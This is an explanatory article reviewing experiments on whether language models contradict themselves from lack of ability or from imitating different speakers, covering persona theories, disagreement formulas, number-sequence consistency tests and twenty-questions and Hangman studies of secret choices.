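# Experiments that test whether language models contradict themselves from lack of ability or from imitating different speakers

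## Two explanations of why a language model contradicts itself

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. They often contradict themselves. The same model answers yes to a question on one occasion and no on another, or gives two linked questions answers that cannot both be right. Researchers explain such contradictions in two main ways. The *capability-deficit explanation* is that the model cannot reliably work out or recall the answer. The *mixture-of-speakers explanation* is that the model learned to write from many authors who disagree with one another, and it imitates different ones on different occasions. The *speaker* is the author or character whose text the model is in effect continuing.

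If a model contradicts itself because it lacks ability, its wrong answers are fair evidence of what it can do, and fixing them takes a better model. If it does so because it is imitating different speakers, it may already be able to answer correctly, but the prompt didn't lead it to imitate a speaker who would.

The two explanations can be hard to separate, even in a simple case. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an exchange in which someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's assistant, whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in the working it wrote before its reply. It then opened the reply by calling the sum incorrect, reversed itself in the next line, apologised and concluded that the statement was true.

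The model could do the arithmetic, since its working was correct. If the contradiction came from a lack of ability, the model must have failed to carry the result from its working to the first word of its reply. Marks and colleagues note what looks like a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about basic arithmetic, and a model that cannot override such a bias after writing out the right answer is unreliable in the ordinary sense.

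Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the contradiction came from two incompatible versions of the character the model was writing. One answers no to very simple sums, perhaps because such questions tend to be tricks, and the other is helpful and knowledgeable. They compare the model to an actor given inconsistent stage directions. This guess draws on both explanations, because the two answers come from different characters but appear in one reply through a failure of skill. They also concede that people on the internet seldom contradict themselves like this over simple facts, so the case does not look much like imitation of anyone.

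Other contradictions are easier to explain because the model has been told whom to play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) notes that a model can say that the Earth orbits the Sun and, when playing Aristotle, assert the opposite. The second answer doesn't suggest that the model lacks knowledge of astronomy. Contradictions are harder to explain when no one has named a speaker.

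### How one model produces two answers

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. There are two common ways of picking. Under *sampling*, the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% answers no four times in ten. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same model answers yes every time. Greedy decoding hides the disagreement, but the model still gives "no" a probability of 40%, and a small change in the prompt may make "no" the most probable token.

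A model can also contradict itself within a single text under greedy decoding. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a passage that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 completed this way. The narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then says two sentences later that she always made it for them when they were a child. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so chance did not cause the contradiction. Andreas attributes it to the model's failure to track what an author with a coherent set of beliefs could go on to say.

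Developers first train a network on a huge body of text with prediction as its only task, which yields a *base model*. In *post-training*, they train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they prefer. This gives the model its default manner. A base model's training rewards it for matching the text it continues, whether that is a physics textbook or a conspiracy forum, and not for being right.

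Contradiction is also a different thing from error. *Consistency* is the share of repeated, reworded or linked questions on which a model's answers agree, whether or not they are correct. A model that always puts the boiling point of water at 50°C is perfectly consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) puts the same distinction into a formula:

error = bias² + variance

In a multiple-choice test, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently among the options. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the proportion of total error that comes from variance. Only variance shows up as contradiction, but it doesn't show why a model is inconsistent. The model may be guessing, or it may be answering as a different person each time.

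### Where the speaker view comes from

Andreas starts from the fact that the training documents were written by people with beliefs and aims, who disagree with one another. A system that predicts such documents well has to infer from the opening lines what sort of person is writing, and should then continue in a way that fits that person.

Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, whose type is not given in the text. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. Two articles drawn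 at random could contradict each other, though most were individually as consistent as the author they imitated. Andreas draws the strong conclusion that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to hold, as a whole, a belief about any given proposition, and that the beliefs belong instead to the authors it models in context.

The toy experiment shows that training on authors who disagree is enough to produce contradictions of this kind. It cannot show that contradictions arise this way in large models, where beliefs are harder to list and there are far more authors. Andreas points out that real models do not infer their authors as cleanly as the toy model does, since the grilled-cheese passage would not exist if they did.

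*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, made a more general argument. Training on prediction rewards a model for being realistic, and the realistic way to continue a mistaken writer's text is with more mistakes. The essay distinguishes the model, as simulator, from the characters it simulates, much as the laws of physics differ from the objects that obey them. It then argues that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and that their competence is "bounded above but not below by the model's power". This bound matters for the experiments because a model can write like a player weaker than itself but cannot write like a stronger one for long.

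Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea for dialogue. In their account, a model keeps a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, which they call a superposition, rather than settling on one character at the start. Each new sentence rules some characters out. They support this by analogy with a guessing game in which the model's secret object can change when the user regenerates the final answer. Their argument concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how well it holds after post-training.

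Marks and colleagues address that point, and do not claim that the underlying idea is original. A *persona* here is a speaker or type of speaker that a prompt or training has led the model to imitate. According to the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pre-training teaches a distribution over personas, and post-training updates it as evidence would. Each training example gives more weight to hypotheses about the assistant's character that predict the preferred reply, and less to those that predict something else. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which version of the assistant appears in a given conversation. Marks and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming a single coherent persona across contexts. On this account, post-training should reduce contradictions by narrowing the range of speakers, but should not eliminate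 them.

There is some evidence against applying the view directly to assistants. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base models with versions of them that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training that uses people's judgments of a model's replies. The post-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting text, and they failed to match their base models even after retraining on prediction. Some of this loss is expected if post-training narrows the set of speakers, since a model tuned to one character should predict everyone else badly. But it is harder to explain why the loss persists after retraining if post-training only selects among abilities that stay intact. Results from base models therefore do not automatically apply to assistants.

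### The case for a lack of ability

The capability-deficit explanation applies even when a model imitates only one speaker. A model that cannot compute an answer spreads probability across several candidates without strongly favouring any, so sampling produces different answers on different occasions. An irrelevant change of wording can also change which answer it gives. Linked questions can lead to contradictions too, because answering them coherently takes a further inference that the model may not be able to make. Andreas cites work from 2021 and 2022 in which models had particular trouble with negation when the text contained distracting material. A model that mishandles "not" will contradict itself on a statement and its denial, even if it imitates the same speaker throughout.

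Proponents of the speaker view accept much of this. Andreas lists several limits that would produce incoherent text. Inferring an unseen author from text alone is hard to learn, and training often finds the wrong solution. The models of 2022 could take in only a few thousand tokens at once, far too few to hold a person's beliefs and aims. And a network with a fixed number of processing steps cannot in general carry out the open-ended search that planning requires. This last limit applies directly to mathematics and chess, where some problems need more steps than others. Letting the model write out its working helps, but Andreas notes that this leaves less room for text describing the author it is imitating.

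Marks and colleagues also allow for capability deficits. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the character wrong on purpose, may have made an honest mistake, or may have had a purpose outside the story, such as hiding a coded message in the digits. The first possibility corresponds to the mixture-of-speakers explanation and the second to the capability-deficit explanation. Marks and colleagues attribute typical odd mistakes by assistants, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to one of these two. They treat the well-known miscounting of the letter R in "strawberry" as an honest mistake, because the underlying model probably does not know the number.

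So the dispute is seldom about whether deficits exist. It concerns how much of the observed contradiction they account for, and on which questions.

### Noise, wording and ambiguity

Three further causes can pass for either explanation, and an experiment has to deal with them before it can say anything about speakers.

Sampling noise is the simplest explanation for a contradiction, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs. The *resampling floor* is the rate of disagreement between repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, and disagreement between speakers has to exceed it to count as an effect of the speaker. If a model says yes 90% of the time under each of two personas, a single answer from one will differ from a single answer from the other 18% of the time, although the persona has made no difference. Greedy decoding removes this floor, at least in principle, but it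 can make a trivial shift look large. If a persona lowers the probability of yes from 51% to 49%, the greedy answer changes from yes to no.

Irrelevant wording also affects models' answers, so a shift after a persona prompt might have happened with any added paragraph. Researchers can check for this with a comparison prompt of similar length and form that indicates no particular speaker. Sturgeon and colleagues did this in one experiment by replacing a character's biographical facts with neutral facts of matched length.

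Some questions have more than one right answer. Whether a tomato is a fruit depends on whether a botanist or a cook is asking, and two answers do not contradict each other if each is right on its own reading of the question. Such answers can be hard to distinguish from real contradictions, though. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) uses an artificial arithmetic in which different agents interpret the same operator differently. Applied to 3 and 2, the operator gives 5 for an agent who reads it as addition and 1 for an agent who reads it as subtraction. Someone who saw only the outputs, without the agents' names, might think the model could not add.

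Shanahan and colleagues proposed sorting false statements by regenerating the answer many times from the same context. The answers will vary widely in meaning if the model is making things up, and barely vary if it has stored a falsehood. An answer given in the role of a deceiver may also be stable in one context, but asking in other contexts is likely to expose it. The test does not separate the two explanations of contradiction, because a mixture of confident speakers who disagree would also produce widely varying answers to a fixed prompt.

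### The mixture formula and the disagreement identity

The mixture-of-speakers explanation has a simple mathematical form. Let q be a question, c the context around it, a an answer and s a speaker. Then

p(a|q,c) = Σ_s p(s|c) p(a|q,s)

Here p(s|c) is the probability that s is the speaker given the context c, and p(a|q,s) is the probability that s would answer question q with a. The model's probability of answering a is the average of p(a|q,s) over all speakers, weighted by p(s|c).

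Joshi and colleagues add a level to the process behind such a formula. A persona, which is a broad type such as a truthful source, generates individual agents, and each agent generates text. Speakers therefore fall into clusters, so one of a writer's habits, such as a formal style, is evidence about the writer's other habits.

The formula makes two simplifications. The first is that the context affects the answer only by indicating the speaker, which is false if the context also contains a hint or a worked example. The second is that the speaker weights depend only on the context, although the question is also evidence about who is likely to be asking and answering. Counting the question as part of c fixes the second problem. This matters in practice because rewording a question may unintentionally change the implied speaker.

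For yes/no questions the formula leads to an exact division of disagreement into two parts. Write w_s for the weight p(s|c) and p_s for the probability that speaker s says yes. The overall probability of yes is the weighted average p = Σ_s w_s p_s. Now ask the question twice, in separate conversations. The answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse, so

total disagreement = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

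If the speaker had stayed the same both times, the disagreement would have been 2p_s(1 − p_s). Averaging this over speakers gives

average within speakers = Σ_s w_s 2p_s(1 − p_s) = 2p − 2 Σ_s w_s p_s²

The variance of p_s across speakers is Var(p_s) = Σ_s w_s p_s² − p², so the sum on the right equals Var(p_s) + p². Putting that in and rearranging yields the identity:

2p(1 − p) = average disagreement within speakers + 2 Var(p_s)

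The last term is the part that comes from differences between speakers. The table works it out for two equally likely speakers.

| Speakers' chances of saying yes | Total disagreement | Within speakers | Between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

When the two speakers' chances of answering yes are 0.95 and 0.05, the model is imitating two people with firm opinions. When both chances are 0.5, it answers at random whichever speaker it imitates. In both cases, repeating the question without fixing the speaker produces yes half the time and a contradiction in half of all pairs of answers. Only fixing the speaker distinguishes the two cases, because disagreement then drops to 0.095 in the first and stays at 0.50 in the second. The row with 0.9 and 0.3 is probably closer to practice, where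 differences between speakers and randomness within each speaker both cause a non-negligible share of contradictions.

The identity also gives the right way to compare two personas, A and B. The chance that an answer from A differs from an answer from B, minus the average of their two resampling floors, is exactly (p_A − p_B)². If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.3, answers from the two personas disagree 66% of the time, the average floor is 30%, and the excess is 36%, the square of 0.6. The same algebra holds if s stands for different wordings of a question or different positions in a list of options, so a large between-group term shows only that the grouping matters. An experiment has to establish separately that the groups are speakers.

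### What each explanation predicts

A *speaker cue* is anything in the prompt that indicates who is writing, such as a name, a skill rating or the quality of the earlier text. In a *crossed design*, the experimenter tests every speaker cue at every level of task difficulty and repeats each combination often enough to measure its floor.

If a language model contradicts itself because it lacks ability, its answers should rarely disagree on easy problems and often disagree on hard ones, whichever speaker the prompt suggests. Keeping the speaker the same should barely reduce the disagreement. If the model contradicts itself because it imitates different speakers, keeping the speaker the same should reduce disagreement to the level that speaker would produce alone, and changing the speaker should shift the answers toward those the new speaker would favour.

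The most informative problems are easy for the model but answered differently by different speakers. If every speaker gets a problem right, neither explanation predicts a speaker effect. If a problem is too hard for the model, neither predicts much improvement from an expert cue, since imitation cannot supply an ability the model lacks. Questions about popular misconceptions and chess positions that invite elementary blunders are useful because a capable model can get them right and many human authors do not. The two causes can also interact, as when a cue changes the answers only at middling levels of difficulty, and a design that varies one factor at a time would miss this.

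The two explanations also imply different things about larger models. On the capability-deficit explanation, more capable models should contradict themselves less on any fixed set of questions. On the mixture-of-speakers explanation, a larger base model should get better at imitating each speaker, including the mistaken ones. *Simulators* notes that a better predictor is not limited to predicting better agents. There is then no reason to expect the model to settle on one answer when the prompt leaves the speaker open. Its personas may even differ more as it grows if the prompt clearly indicates who is speaking.

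The two explanations are harder to separate in data than this contrast suggests. Larger models may detect fainter cues and so infer a definite speaker from a prompt that seems neutral to a smaller model. Assistants have also been through post-training, which narrows the range of speakers while developers raise ability by other means. Evidence that larger models are more consistent therefore fits the capability-deficit explanation without excluding the other. However, the "hot mess theory", which Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, suggests that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence increases. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which takes its name from the theory, measures incoherence as a ratio that can rise even while a model contradicts itself less often, provided that its systematic errors shrink faster still.

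### Reading a model's internal state

Researchers can look for evidence inside a model as well as in its behaviour. While a model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them. The researcher collects activations for examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that weren't used to fit it. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one might compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the model.

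Probes can help decide between the explanations by testing whether a model that gives a wrong answer still represents the right one internally. If it does, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation of the error. Probes can also look for a representation of the speaker. In the encyclopedia experiment, a probe that read the network's state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. The signal is much weaker in larger models. Joshi and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, to predict from the question alone whether its answer would be truthful. The probe on the best layer reached an F1 score of about 65%, where 100% means no missed cases and no false alarms. This is better than guessing but far from reliable, and Joshi and colleagues allow that the probe may be detecting the style of a question or a false assumption in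 it.

The main limit of probes is that they can find information in the activations that doesn't affect what the model writes. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes. Andreas also did this. When he set the network's starting state to the average of its states on A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. He also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, many by people who disagree about the same products. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and forcing that unit to its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the text that followed.

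A second difficulty, which Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that their truth probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of anything like belief. They address this partly by comparing two sets of claims matched by topic, one that a historical figure would have accepted and one that the figure would have rejected. All the claims are false today, so any difference in the probes' output between the sets cannot come from truth itself.

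### Three traps in interpreting the results

When nobody observes the speakers, the mixture formula fits any data. For example, the model that tosses a fair coin can be described as an even mixture of a speaker who always says yes and a speaker who always says no, which makes the within-speaker term zero and puts all of the 0.50 between speakers. The same construction works for any probability. The mixture explanation can be tested only if the experimenter names the speakers beforehand and can prompt the model to imitate each one separately. Marks and colleagues' account of the 3 + 5 = 8 reply has not yet met this standard, because they inferred a character who says no to simple sums from the model's own "no". Their guess could gain some support if, for instance, the false denials disappeared once the prompt made it clear that the questions contained no tricks.

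Speaker cues can change the task along with the speaker. A model told to write as a schoolchild may give a short answer with no working, and one told to write as a professor may go through the problem step by step. If the professor prompt leads to a higher score, the extra computation may be the whole reason. Cues made of earlier text can also make the task harder, since a chess game full of blunders leads to strange positions that are hard for anyone to play. Experimenters can guard against this by holding the problem and the permitted amount of working constant. They can also look at which errors occur, not just how many. Imitating a person with a known mistaken belief should produce that particular mistake, whereas a harder task should produce errors of many kinds.

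A capable model that imitates a weak speaker looks just like a weak model. A low score may therefore reflect the speaker the prompt called up rather than the network's limit, and *Simulators* criticizes standard tests of language models for inviting this confusion. Experimenters can check by asking the same question with a prompt that suggests a stronger speaker. If the model then reliably answers correctly, with the working held constant, it had the ability all along. If it still fails, it may lack the ability, or a different prompt might work, since no prompt is guaranteed to draw out the best a model can do.

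## Questions with several permitted answers: number sequences and the secret-object game

If a question has only one right answer, a model that contradicts itself has made at least one error, which may come from a lack of knowledge. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking questions with several right answers. A model can then contradict itself even when each answer is correct on its own. In that case, the model was able to answer correctly but failed to commit to one answer.

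Either explanation can account for a model's failure to commit to one answer when a question permits several. The model may be imitating different speakers who prefer different answers, or it may be unable to keep track of its own earlier choice, which is a lack of ability though not of knowledge. Researchers have used two designs with such questions, one based on number sequences and the other on a guessing game.

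### The sequence 7, 11, 15

In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) started from the speaker view and tested whether a model would stick to one answer when several were valid. They used OpenAI's models of the time, which newer ones have since surpassed.

One example is the sequence 7, 11, 15, for which both 19 and 15 are valid next numbers. The obvious rule is 4x + 3, starting at x = 1, which gives 19 next. Another rule is (3x) OR 3, starting at x = 2, where OR combines two binary numbers by putting a 1 wherever either has a 1. For x = 2, 3x is 6, or 110 in binary, and combining it with 3, or 011, gives 111, which is 7. The same rule gives 11 for x = 3 and 15 for x = 4. It gives 15 again for x = 5, because 3x is then 15, or 1111 in binary, and combining it with 3 leaves it unchanged.

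The experiment used two separate conversations. The model gave the next number in one and a rule, as a line of Python code, in the other. Neither conversation contained the answer from the other. Both prompts listed the permitted types of rule, so the model could in principle see that a sequence was ambiguous. The researchers then ran the model's rule to check whether it produced the original numbers followed by the model's own next number. They called this *cross-context consistency*. A model that answers 19 and 4x + 3 passes, as does one that answers 15 and (3x) OR 3. A model that answers 19 and (3x) OR 3 fails, although each answer is valid on its own.

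With greedy decoding, text-davinci-003 was consistent 66.9% of the time, gpt-3.5-turbo 74.7% and gpt-4 82.2%, averaged over sequences of different lengths. Bartsch and colleagues compared these scores with baselines of 8.5%, 10.0% and 15.2%, which the models would get if they chose at random among valid answers, independently in the two conversations.

The baselines are probably too low. They depend on each model's accuracy on unambiguous sequences, where text-davinci-003 gave the exact rule only 31% of the time. The model must have done better on ambiguous sequences, because a pair of answers counts as consistent only if the rule reproduces the sequence, and 67% of its pairs were consistent. A model that always found valid answers and chose evenly between two possible next numbers would agree with itself half the time. All three models also beat this higher baseline.

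But a model can beat either baseline without keeping track of its choices. If it picks 4x + 3 over the alternative nine times in ten in both conversations, its answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, even though the conversations are independent. Under greedy decoding, they would always match. The models' judgments of their own answers also suggest that a shared preference, rather than self-knowledge, produced the agreement. When the researchers showed a model its own rule and next number and asked whether they were consistent, the two weaker models answered yes too often, and gpt-4 answered no too often.

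### Making the same sequences harder

Bartsch and colleagues varied the difficulty for the same model by writing the sequences in binary (base 2) instead of decimal (base 10). The results also let us separate two reasons for failing the consistency check. A model may give a rule that doesn't produce the sequence, which is a lack of ability, or a correct rule that doesn't match its next number. The table gives percentages of sequences, except in the last column, which is calculated from the two before it.

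| Model and notation | Numbers shown | Wrong rule | Correct rule, next number matches | Correct rule, next number differs | Share of correct rules that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4, base 10 | 4 | 28 | 70 | 2 | 97% |
| gpt-4, base 10 | 2 | 9 | 88 | 3 | 97% |
| gpt-4, base 2 | 4 | 74 | 23 | 4 | 85% |
| gpt-4, base 2 | 2 | 66 | 19 | 15 | 56% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, base 10 | 4 | 28 | 65 | 4 | 94% |
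| gpt-3.5-turbo, base 10 | 2 | 46 | 38 | 16 | 70% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, base 2 | 4 | 84 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, base 2 | 2 | 83 | 9 | 3 | 75% |

Most of the inconsistent answers included a wrong rule, even though the design was meant to rule out ignorance as a cause. When gpt-4 saw four numbers in base 10, it gave a correct rule that did not match its next number in only 2% of cases. That figure and the others in its column are upper limits on failure to commit, because the next number may simply have been wrong.

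The models gave correct rules much less often in binary notation, and their consistency also fell. Bartsch and colleagues report a very strong correlation between the two. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, since a wrong rule will seldom give the same next number as the model's other answer. The last column avoids this problem, and for gpt-4 it still falls, from 97% to 85% with four numbers shown and from 97% to 56% with two. For gpt-3.5-turbo it falls with four numbers but not with two, where only 12% of the model's rules in base 2 were correct. The results support the capability-deficit explanation, at least for gpt-4, because making the task harder without changing the speaker produced more contradictions.

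### Changing the instructions and the speaker

In another test, Bartsch and colleagues kept the same sequences but changed the instructions, varying the task and the speaker independently. Of the three task instructions, one told the model to make its rule and its next number agree, one asked for the most likely answer, and one told it to choose at random if several answers were valid. The choice of instruction made little difference to consistency, which they call strong evidence that the instruction does not affect the relationship between capability and consistency.

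That claim seems too strong for the instruction to choose at random. Under greedy decoding, a model could respond to the instruction by spreading its probabilities more evenly and still give the same answer, as long as that answer remained the most likely. The instruction to be consistent had little room to improve results, at least for gpt-4 in base 10. When gpt-4 found a correct rule there, its next number already matched it 97% of the time.

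There is much less information about the speaker instructions. According to the abstract, consistency held up when the speaker changed, but the appendices include only the task instructions and break down results by model, notation and sequence length, not by speaker. The roles appear in slides from the same project, *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*. The researchers asked the model to respond as GPT-3, GPT-1 (OpenAI's much weaker model from 2018) or a smart human would. They had not yet found a role or task prompt that meaningfully changed consistency, but they described these results as early and gave no separate figures for the roles.

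If the models ignored the role prompts, this null result is no evidence about whether speakers matter. The experiment needed a check that the models had followed the prompts, and the researchers already had the data for one. On the unambiguous sequences, the original GPT-3 model, davinci, gave the right rule only 6% of the time and the right next number 20% of the time, compared with 59% and 79% for gpt-4. If gpt-4 had answered as GPT-3 would, its accuracy should have fallen a long way towards GPT-3's. A large fall in accuracy with no change in consistency would have been interesting. If accuracy had not changed either, the prompt probably had no effect.

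Even an effective role prompt would have tested only part of the mixture-of-speakers explanation. The experiment was meant to test whether some simulated speakers are more self-consistent than others, so each comparison used two answers given in the same role. The mixture explanation mainly predicts contradictions between roles, such as between the smart human's next number and GPT-1's rule. Number sequences are also poorly suited to finding such contradictions, because human authors probably disagree very little about how to continue them. For example, few people would continue 7, 11, 15 with another 15.

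### The alternatives a model does not choose

To see what lay behind the greedy answers, Bartsch and colleagues looked at the probabilities that text-davinci-003 gave to other answers. It was the only model tested whose token probabilities OpenAI made available, and then only for the top five tokens. Let S be the sequence, c′ a valid next number that the model did not choose, and z any invalid one. The model passed the test if

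P(c′|S) > P(z|S) for every invalid z

It usually passed when asked for next numbers. It did much worse on rules, even when the researchers made the task multiple choice, and its best pass rate there was 30%. They conclude that models that seem consistent usually give significant probability to alternative answers, so ordinary sampling could produce those answers.

The test compares only the order of the probabilities, though, not their size. The median log probability was about −13.8 for valid next numbers that the model did not choose and about −20.7 for invalid ones. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are roughly one in a million and one in a billion. A typical valid alternative was then about a thousand times more likely than a typical invalid one, but would still almost never appear. Some alternatives must have had much higher probabilities than the median, and those could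 cause contradictions. Still, the medians don't suggest that the model gave two answers similar probabilities. The researchers also note that some next numbers may rank highly just because the resulting sequences are common in the training data.

They also asked the models to list up to five possible answers. The models named at most 41% of the valid next numbers and 49% of the valid rules, but most of the answers they listed were valid. So the models could often produce a second valid answer when asked, even though they rarely switched to it unprompted.

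### Twenty questions without an object

A model can give 19 again in a new conversation without remembering its earlier answer, because 19 is the obvious choice. In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. But many objects are equally good choices here, so the first player has to pick one and remember it.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chat model playing this game never chooses an object. When a user tells it to think of something, it replies that it has, and then produces each answer to fit the previous ones. Many objects are alive and smaller than a cat, for example, and each further answer rules out some of them. When the user gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that still fits. Their evidence is that if the user regenerates this last reply, the model sometimes names a different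 object that also fits every answer. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

They use the unchosen object as an analogy for the speaker, which they think the model also leaves open. The analogy doesn't show that different speakers produced the different objects, because a single author who hadn't yet chosen an object could also name any of them.

### A test of the game

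In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the game into an experiment. They gave a model a list of ten numbers between 0 and 99, or ten objects such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model asked the yes/no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model in the copy which item it had chosen. It replied with a digit from 0 to 9 for the item's place in the list. The original conversation continued without this exchange, so the model never saw its earlier answers about which item it had chosen.

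The *drift rate* is the share of turns on which the chosen item changed. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random sampling is, to zero wherever possible, so sampling noise should explain little of the drift. The versions "with reasoning" write out their working before they reply. The researchers could not set the temperature to zero for some of these, including Claude's.

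| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

At least 94% of games included at least one change wherever Luo and colleagues report the figure. Reasoning did not reliably help. In the number game, it made Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek change numbers more often and Claude less often. In the object game, it improved DeepSeek's results and worsened Claude's. The researchers suggest that reasoning models overthink the simple number game, but they did not test this.

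They also had another model look for contradictions among the yes/no answers. The paper's formula counts games without contradictions, but they treat lower scores as better in the table and discussion, so the scores are presumably rates of contradiction. On that reading, GPT-4o never contradicted itself in its answers, although its chosen item changed in every game, which is the pattern Shanahan and colleagues described. DeepSeek's answers contradicted one another in 81% of number games without reasoning and 29% with it. In object games, the rates were 41% and 7%. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped DeepSeek keep its answers consistent, as expected under the capability-deficit explanation, but it did not make the hidden choice stable.

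Luo and colleagues describe the changes as drift in the model's internal belief, which may assume too much. The probe shows what the model would name if asked at that point, but a model that had never chosen anything would also have to name something. The results are therefore equally consistent with a changing belief and with no such belief.

### Missing memory

A simpler possible explanation for the changing object is that the model has nowhere to keep its choice. At each turn it works from the text of the conversation, which doesn't include the secret choice. A reasoning model can write the choice down in its reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard this before the next turn. Shanahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that the problem was easy to fix by having the model record the object in a monologue hidden from the user, or in code within the visible conversation.

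Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that the choice shifts unless the model has its selected target in the context. That would be direct evidence for the missing-memory reading, but they give no results for that condition. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*.

The paper begins with a proof that a model restricted to the public conversation cannot guarantee answers consistent with its secret while the conversation still allows more than one secret. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached the pattern CA_, the word could be CAT or CAR, and the player guesses T. The host must fill in the letter if the word is CAT and say that there is no T if it is CAR. A model given only the conversation has the same probability of giving each reply in both cases, so it cannot always be right in both.

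The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation, so it does not cover a model that always picks CAT. Such a model could play consistently without memory, because it would arrive at the same word every turn. This may partly explain why training can reduce drift. When Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model to keep its probabilities close to those at the first probe, its drift rate in the number game fell from 37% to 14%. The model had no new memory, but its choice had become more predictable from the text. However, 95% of games still included a change.

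Baldelli and colleagues tested four openly available reasoning models from 2025 on two games. In Hangman, the model chose the word. In the other game, it played a patient with a hidden illness while a simulated medical student asked about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the conversation, including the one revealed. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed secret and no to the other four, and failed if it had already given the secret away.

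They compared models whose working disappeared after each turn with models that kept it. They also tried a short private note that the model had to rewrite every turn. The table gives the percentage of 50 games passed in each condition.

| Game and memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, working discarded | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, working kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
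| Hangman, private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Illness, working discarded | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Illness, working kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Illness, private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

In Hangman, giving the models a memory for private notes fixed most of the failures. With the same instructions, the same models went from passing at most 12% of games to passing at least 76%. The notes were typically under 100 tokens long, so the models did not need to keep all their working. Existing memory systems, which mainly store and retrieve what was said in the public conversation, did not help in Hangman. They scored between 0% and 14%, as one would expect if the problem is that the secret was never in the conversation.

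The results of the illness game are less clear. Memory helped three of the models, but Qwen3 32B barely improved. It tended to reveal its illness during the conversation, which counts as a failure however good its memory is. Using memory also takes some skill. When Baldelli and colleagues let Qwen3 32B choose when to rewrite its note, it passed only 12% of Hangman games, compared with 92% when the program made it rewrite the note every turn.

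Some of the failures also reflect how models answer yes/no questions. Without memory, GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected all five candidates, including the one it had named as its secret in another copy. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the illness game, but in Hangman it often said yes to several words. A tendency to say no, like the one Marks and colleagues noticed in simple arithmetic, can therefore make a model fail this test, but it cannot explain why the same model passes once it has a record of its choice.

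Besides testing these four models, Baldelli and colleagues document Hangman failures in the ordinary chat interfaces of ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they did not measure how often these failures occur. A developer could fix the problem in a chat interface by keeping a private record between turns, without changing the model.

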